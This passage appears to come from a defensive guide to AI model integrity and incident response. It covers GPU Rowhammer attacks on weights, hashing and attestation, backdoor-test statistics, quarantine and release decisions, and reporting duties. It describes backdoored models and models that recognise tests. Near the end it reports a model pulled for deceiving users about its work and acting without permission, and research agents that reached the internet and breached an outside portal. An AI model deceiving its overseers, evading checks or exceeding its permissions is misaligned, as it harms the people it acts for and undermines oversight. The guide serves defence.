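In August 2026 the same group published a stronger attack, *GPUThor*. It produced between 500 and 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier attacks on graphics cards, enough to get past error correction. On four workstation cards, an ordinary program could use the flips to take control of the whole computer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports 387 double errors, which the card detected but couldn't repair. In two other cases, three bits flipped together and the card's error correction produced a wrong value without reporting an error.

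Error correction is still worth having, because detected double errors outnumbered silent ones by almost 200 to 1. An operator who watches the card's error counts would probably notice an attack before it silently changed a weight. The researchers advise treating a sudden rise in corrected errors as an attack in progress.

All four cards use GDDR6 memory. NVIDIA and the researchers saw no flips on several other types, including the high-bandwidth memory in many data-centre cards, though the paper reportedly warns that a takeover may still be possible on the A100. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* says that the newer Hopper and Blackwell cards switch on their built-in error correction automatically. Someone has to check the setting on older cards. OSG (2026), a network of research computing sites, also tells its members to confirm that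 the computer restricts which parts of its main memory the card can reach, and warns that a driver update alone does not solve the problem.

According to the researchers, only new hardware can fix it completely. Until then, the best protection is not to share a card with anyone untrusted. For the same reason, an examiner working in a holding area shouldn't run a suspect model's code on a card that also serves customers, even from a separate virtual machine.

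The operator can also hash the weights in the card's memory at regular intervals. Gan and Ghodsi measured Sentry only at loading, but an operator could also run it later. An hourly check would catch any lasting change to the weights. If each pass took 15 seconds, it would use about 0.4% of the card's time.

However, a change at a random moment would go unnoticed for half an hour on average, and a service that handles ten requests a second would give 18,000 answers in that time. Rehashing also misses errors in the temporary data that a model computes for each request, and an intruder who has taken over the computer can fake the result.

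A mismatch may be a hardware fault. Before reloading the model, the operator should save the altered weights and compare them with the approved ones. A few scattered single-bit changes suggest a fault or a Rowhammer attack, whereas changes throughout a layer suggest that a person or program rewrote it.

### Checking a model on someone else's computer

A customer who uses a model through a supplier's service has no files to hash. Hardware attestation can give them evidence of which model is running. It relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into a processor or graphics card, along with a certificate that lets anyone check signatures made with that key. The check works roughly like this:

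1. When the computer starts, the hardware hashes the firmware and software that it loads. This includes a loading program, which in turn hashes the model.
2. The customer sends a random number, so that the supplier can't reuse an old reply.
3. The hardware signs a statement with all the hashes, the random number and the public key of the customer's encrypted connection.
4. The customer verifies the signature and compares the hashes with the ones they expect.

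The hardware has no built-in way to identify a model, so the model's hash is only as trustworthy as the loading program. The customer, or someone they trust, must be able to read that program's source code and confirm that it produces the expected hash. The supplier can keep the weights secret and publish only their hash. Including the connection's key prevents a supplier from presenting a genuine statement from one computer while answering requests from another.

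A mismatch can show the customer that a supplier has quietly switched to a more heavily quantized model or a different fine-tune. A backdoored model would still pass if it was the model the customer expected. The statement also describes the model only at loading, so it would not reveal a bit that flipped an hour later.

Genuine hardware can fail the check as well. NVIDIA warns that Hopper cards may fail attestation after a repair that permanently switches off a faulty memory channel, because older drivers don't recognise the changed hardware. The customer should ask the supplier about repairs and driver versions before concluding that someone has tampered with the machine.

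Researchers have also broken attestation by extracting signing keys from more than one manufacturer's protected processors, in some cases after attaching equipment to the server. Anyone with such a key can sign a statement that software ran when it didn't. Manufacturers can repair some of these weaknesses and withdraw the certificates of affected hardware, so the customer should reject withdrawn certificates and outdated firmware. But a cloud supplier has physical access to its own servers, so attestation protects better against a careless supplier or a remote intruder than against a supplier determined to cheat.

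### A schedule of checks

The following schedule would suit a large model that an organisation runs on its own graphics cards.

| When | What to check | What to do if a check fails |
|---|---|---|
| At download | The signature, the hash of every file, and the exact version of every part, including any code from other repositories | Keep the model in the holding area |
| At each load | The hash of every file against the released manifest, and the versions of the loader, libraries and driver | Refuse to load a changed file and quarantine it. Refuse unapproved software until someone has reviewed it |
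| Hourly | The hash of the weights in the card's memory, and the card's memory error counts | Move users to another copy, save the altered weights, then reload from checked files |
| After any change | Everything in the "each load" row, plus a short behaviour test on the exact combination that will run | Return to the last approved combination |

"Any change" includes a new adapter, setting, driver or loader version, as well as a hardware repair or a move to another machine. After updating the loader, the operator should also test it with a deliberately altered file and a harmless model containing custom code that nobody has allowed. The loader should refuse both. This test is well worth the few minutes it takes, because Hugging Face had to repair the safeguard in diffusers repeatedly during 2026.

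The hourly check is the hardest to set up, because few operators have software that can hash weights on the card. Operators without it can instead restart each copy of the model once a day from freshly checked files. This removes any altered weights but doesn't reveal whether there were any, so operators who choose it should watch the error counts more closely.

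## Deciding whether to release, repair or destroy

The checks usually leave an examiner with mixed results. A model might have a valid signature and pass both a code scan and a backdoor test that misses many backdoors. Some failures justify rejecting an artifact, but releasing one requires more than a single passed check because each check covers only part of what could be wrong.

### What each result settles

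In this table, rejecting an artifact means keeping those exact bytes out of service while preserving the locked copy.

| Check | What a pass rules out | What it leaves open | Is a failure alone enough to reject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Changes since someone recorded the expected hash | Anything that was already wrong by then | Yes, for this copy. A fresh copy may pass |
| Signature from an accepted signer | Changes by anyone without the signer's key or identity | A stolen identity, or a bad model signed in good faith | Yes, if it is invalid. If it is missing, only when the publisher signs everything |
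| Provenance record | A mistake about the source or process, if the record's signer is reliable | False claims, and tampering during training | No. Many sound models have no record |
| Rebuild of a quantized file | Changes to the weights during or after quantization | Problems in the original weights | No. The wrong settings also cause a mismatch |
| Code scan with a permitted list | Calls to functions outside the list | Misuse of permitted functions, and harmful text | Yes, if a person confirms malicious code. An unfamiliar function only justifies a hold |
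| Template and configuration review | Instructions and code references that a careful reader would notice | Subtle wording, and the weights | Yes, for this file. The weights may be usable with a clean template |
| Backdoor test | Nothing for certain, though some backdoors become less likely | Triggers of a kind the test can't find | Yes, if the recovered trigger reproduces the behaviour. A high score alone is not enough |
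| Behaviour test | Frequent faults under the tested conditions | Rare triggers, and a model that recognises the test | Yes, if the fault would do serious harm in the planned use, whatever its cause |
| Integrity code on a memory entry | Edits by anyone without the key | False content that the agent stored itself | Yes, for that entry |
| Hash at loading | Changes between release and loading | Later changes in memory, and a flawed loader | Yes, for that load |

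When an artifact passes every check, or when a failed check is not enough to reject it, the examiner has to estimate how likely the artifact is to be bad.

### A flagged file in routine intake

An examiner can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a test result should change the estimated chance that an artifact is bad. The calculation needs the share of artifacts estimated to be bad before testing (the prior), the test's detection rate and its false alarm rate. The easiest way to do it is to imagine a large batch and count how many good and bad artifacts would get that result.

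The Hugging Face survey described earlier found five malicious models among 226,310 GGUF repositories. Suppose each repository is one file, and a scanner detects 99% of bad files and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones (both rates are invented for illustration). On average, it would flag 4.95 of the five bad files and about 226 good ones, so only about 2% of the flagged files would be bad.

The same calculation as a formula is

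P(bad if flagged) = (detection rate × prior) / (detection rate × prior + false alarm rate × (1 − prior)).

A flagged file is still about 98% likely to be sound. But the flag raises the probability that the file is bad almost a thousandfold, from one in 45,000 to one in 47, which justifies holding it until a person has looked at it. An operator who takes in 1,000 files a year would expect about one false alarm in that time, so reviewing flagged files is a small burden. A hub that scans everything would have 231 flagged files to examine.

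The prior is uncertain because it is based only on the malicious files that one survey found. If there were really 50, about 18% of flagged files would be malicious. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.01% would have the same effect.

### A clean result after a breach

Now suppose that an intruder controlled a supplier's account for a week, and that an operator downloaded a model during that week. Investigators estimate a 20% chance that the intruder tampered with it. A backdoor test detects 60% of tampered models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. These rates are also invented. Among 1,000 models in this situation, the results would be:

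| | Flagged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Sound | 40 | 760 | 800 |

Of the 840 models with a clean result, 80 have been tampered with, so a clean result still leaves a 9.5% chance of tampering. If the test had flagged the model, the chance would have risen to 75%.

The 20% prior is a judgement, and other investigators might choose a different figure. With a prior of 5%, a clean result would leave about a 2% chance of tampering, and with a prior of 50% it would leave about 30%. The examiner should try several priors and see whether the decision changes.

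Before running more tests, the examiner should ask the supplier for a manifest signed before the breach. If the hashes of the model's files match the manifest, the intruder can't have changed those files, and they need no more testing for this breach.

### Tests with the same blind spot

If no such manifest exists, the examiner may want to run a second backdoor test. If this test has the same error rates as the first and its misses are unrelated to the first test's, it would catch 48 of the 80 remaining tampered models and pass 722 of the 760 sound ones. A model that passed both tests would then have a 32 in 754 chance, or about 4%, of having been tampered with. A third such test would reduce that to about 2%.

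This reasoning fails if the tests miss the same backdoors. Suppose both tests search for fixed phrases, and the 80 tampered models that the first test missed are all triggered by ideas instead. The second test will miss all 80 too. It will also wrongly flag 38 sound models, leaving 802 models that pass both tests, of which 80 are tampered. That is 10%, slightly worse than after one test, and ten more tests of the same type wouldn't help.

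Other checks can miss the same problem. Two scanners may have the same gap in their lists of forbidden functions. A model that recognises tests may behave well in all of them. If an intruder has edited the list of expected hashes, comparing a file with that list on three machines will give the same wrong answer on each.

The examiner can measure how often both tests miss the same backdoored models by running them on 100 models with known backdoors. If each test misses 40 and their misses are unrelated, both should miss about 16 of the same models. If both miss the same 38, the second test catches only 2 of the 40 that the first missed. Without such data, it is safer to choose a second test that works differently, such as following a trigger search with a comparison against a trusted version of the model, and to give a second clean result less weight than it would deserve if the misses were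 unrelated.

### Choosing what to do with the artifact

The same 9.5% risk can be acceptable for one use and too high for another. Suppose replacing the model would cost $10,000 in work and lost time. If the model runs an accounts agent that could lose $500,000, the expected loss from keeping it is 9.5% of that, or $47,500, so the operator should replace it. If it only summarises public documents and could do at most $20,000 of damage, the expected loss is $1,900, and keeping it is reasonable.

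In general, replacement is worthwhile when the chance of tampering is higher than the cost of replacement divided by the possible loss. For the accounts agent, the threshold is 2%. This threshold is cautious, because a tampered model won't always cause the full loss. It is a poor guide when the harm could be irreversible or affect people outside the organisation.

| Option | What favours it | Main drawback |
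|---|---|---|
| Release | The artifact has passed every required check, and the remaining risk is small compared with the cost of delay | Full exposure if the checks missed something |
| Release with fewer permissions | Some doubt remains, users need the model soon, and most of the possible harm would come through its tools or data | The model can still give bad advice |
| Replace with a verified copy | The doubt concerns this copy, and a copy from before the suspected tampering exists | Doesn't help if the publisher's original is bad |
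| Rebuild from trusted inputs | The possible harm is large, no clean copy exists, and the operator still trusts the base model and data | Can take days or months, and produces a new artifact to check |
| Destroy | The artifact is confirmed bad, and keeping it is dangerous or unlawful | Irreversible |

Replacement is usually the best choice when possible, because it is quick and doesn't depend on how good the backdoor tests are. Training the suspect weights further is a weaker repair than rebuilding, because a backdoor can survive it.

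An organisation should rarely destroy a rejected file, because the file does little harm in locked storage and someone may need it later. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face four months earlier and other incidents. An organisation should therefore ask its lawyers before destroying anything connected with an incident. If it destroys a file, it should keep the hashes and the examiner's report so it can still recognise other copies.

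In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but hoped to train later models from the same base. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Reusing the base makes sense if the fault came from training done after the base was built, but if the base itself were suspect, the new models could inherit the problem.

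### Published criteria for release

The Coalition for Secure AI tells responders to recreate or retrain a compromised model from trusted baselines. Before the model returns to full service, it tells them to test the model's robustness and bias, check its performance and fairness against set thresholds, and try to reproduce the original attack. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) write in *When the Playbook Breaks* that a new system prompt, filter or round of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas, so responders need to test more than the repaired fault. They recommend running a fixed set of attack and ordinary-use tests and not deploying the system until it passes them all.

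On 16 October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should carry out a structured risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment, and start or resume only when their leadership is satisfied. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that developers should also confirm they have contained the problem before the agents resume work.

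NIST is still preparing its more general advice. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to update its main guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a more dangerous level of capability, it may treat the model as if it has. The framework is meant for very large harms, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so it gives little help in deciding whether a customer service model is safe enough. But its rule about unresolved doubt is useful at any scale. An operator can decide in advance that an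 inconclusive test means failure for a model that will make payments and fewer permissions for one that won't.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company concedes that such documentation can't yet be as rigorous as that for aviation or nuclear power.

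### Who decides

The approver needs to hear about the effects of each day of delay from the team that wants the model back, and about the results of the checks from the examiner, but should report to neither. Otherwise a manager with a launch date to meet may end up deciding whether the evidence is good enough.

OpenAI has divided roles in a similar way for its own releases. In 2025, it described how its Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, while the company's leadership decides. The company later put its safety team inside its research organisation so that safety staff take part in decisions about a model from the start. According to The Next Web, critics argue that such a team has less structural independence. Both arguments have merit, and an operator can act on both by involving examiners early and having someone outside the project give final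 approval.

According to thezvi's summary, OpenAI's training guidelines call for written dissents and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. thezvi argues for adding the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to stop a model isn't concentrated at one level of management. So many approvals may suit a laboratory training a very capable model, but for routine downloads they would cause long delays and encourage people to avoid the process. One approver is enough for a model without tools, while an agent that can make payments might need two or three.

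The operator should name these people before an incident. Meghnagi and colleagues list at least four potential owners of an AI incident: security operations, the AI platform team, the application's owner, and the privacy or legal office. They warn that nobody responds if these owners' roles are unclear.

### The written record

A useful record lets someone who wasn't involved understand the decision and know when to reopen it. For the model from the breached supplier, it might read:

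> The model with manifest 7ac1… was held on 3 March after the supplier reported a breach. The estimated chance of tampering was 20% before testing and 9.5% after one trigger search found nothing. No test covered triggers that are ideas. The examiner recommended replacing the model, but it was released on 14 March to summarise public documents, without tools or customer data. Approval ends on 14 June, or immediately if the supplier revises the dates of the breach.

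The last sentence follows a practice in OpenAI's framework, which requires the company to record why it considers a risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. The full record should also include each tool's version, raw output and any measured error rates. If an AI tool did some of the analysis, the record should include its confidence scores. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, suggests sharing such findings with their context and confidence scores, and having people check an AI tool's estimate of how far an incident has spread.

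### A time limit on quarantine

Without a deadline, a hold can turn into a rejection that nobody decided on, and waiting users may get the model some other way. The deadline should depend on the artifact. It might be a day for a memory entry that an agent needs, two weeks for a new download, and a month for a model from a breached supplier.

If the time allowed for the examination runs out, the artifact should stay in quarantine and the decision should go to a more senior person, who can choose an option or grant one extension with a written reason. If release were automatic, an attacker could get a compromised artifact out of quarantine by slowing down the examination. If nobody wants the artifact any more, the approver can reject it and keep the locked copy.

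When OpenAI paused training in September 2026, it set a condition for resuming instead of a deadline. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that, according to a spokesperson, training would resume only when the company was confident in its additional safeguards and alignment improvements. Training resumed after 11 days. Such a condition avoids a rushed restart, but outsiders can't judge whether the company has met it unless the company also says what evidence would be enough.

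### Returning to service

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring a service in phases, with leadership approval at the most important ones. An operator could first send the model copies of real requests without showing its answers to users, then let it answer 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. The operator should restore the model's access to tools last.

A staged release works well for finding ordinary faults. If a fault affects one request in 5,000, it will almost certainly appear during a stage with 50,000 requests. But the same stage would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, just as a benchmark would. A stage without incidents is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, and an operator who still has doubts should limit the model's permissions for much longer than the stage lasts.

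Before the model returns to service, someone should also test the means of stopping it. OpenAI's monitoring caught the research model that reached the internet on 20 September, but the automatic kill switch then failed. According to Tom's Hardware, the training run continued for two and a half hours, until engineers stopped it by hand.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, OpenAI's newer stop system, which covers research in which models act as agents. Each such job must have an approved safety case. An operator could similarly make a model's permission to run depend on its release record, so that withdrawing the release approval also stops the model.

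Any of the following should send the artifact back to quarantine:

- A hash no longer matches the release record.
- The supplier or a security advisory reports a problem that the examiner didn't consider.
- The model tries to use a tool, account or network address outside its permissions, even if a control blocks the attempt.
- The model misbehaves in a way that the operator can't explain by its prompt, settings or data.
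- A condition in the release record no longer holds.

Blocked attempts are worth recording even though they cause no damage, because the next attempt may get through a gap in the controls. thezvi argues that an attempt should count as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it. The US agencies have a separate category, the near-miss, for events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident.

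A better detector is also a reason to retest a released model, though the model can usually stay in service during the test. OpenAI's framework has the company consider every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. An operator could review its released models on the same schedule.

### Duties to report

A suspect file that never ran often creates no duty to report, because legal duties usually depend on consequences, such as a leak of personal data or the disruption of an essential service. But the Coalition for Secure AI considers an attack on a model's integrity, even an indirect one, to be a breach in itself, so an operator who finds a planted backdoor should ask a lawyer even if no data leaked.

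Several laws may apply to the same incident:

- **EU AI Act:** under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents.
- **Other EU rules:** GDPR covers breaches of personal data, NIS2 covers essential services, and DORA covers financial institutions.
- **California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act:** developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents.
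- **Other US rules:** all 50 states have laws on notifying people about data breaches, and separate rules cover health care, finance and critical infrastructure.

Reporting deadlines can be much shorter than the time a thorough examination takes. As adopted, GDPR gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach after becoming aware of it, and NIS2 requires an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. An operator therefore can't wait for the release decision before reporting. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend working out in advance which rules apply to each AI system.

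The cause of an incident can also affect how an organisation should classify it. If an agent sends customer records to an unknown address without being instructed to, this may be a "control incident" under the US agencies' definition. The definition doesn't cover the same action if an attacker caused it with a backdoor or a malicious prompt, because the agencies treat it as instructed. An examiner may be unable to determine the cause in the first few days. The incident report should then describe what happened, say that the cause is unknown, and leave the classification for an update.

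Everyone affected needs to know so they can protect themselves, even if the law doesn't require an organisation to tell them. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Services Australia that its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, according to Tom's Hardware. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by late October 2026 the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) described a new process the company had introduced for staff to report safety issues internally.

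If a suspect agent has entered someone else's system, the operator should warn the system's owner as soon as it has confirmed the access, even if the agent's model will be in quarantine for weeks. The owner can change passwords and search the system's logs on the first day, without knowing why the agent entered.
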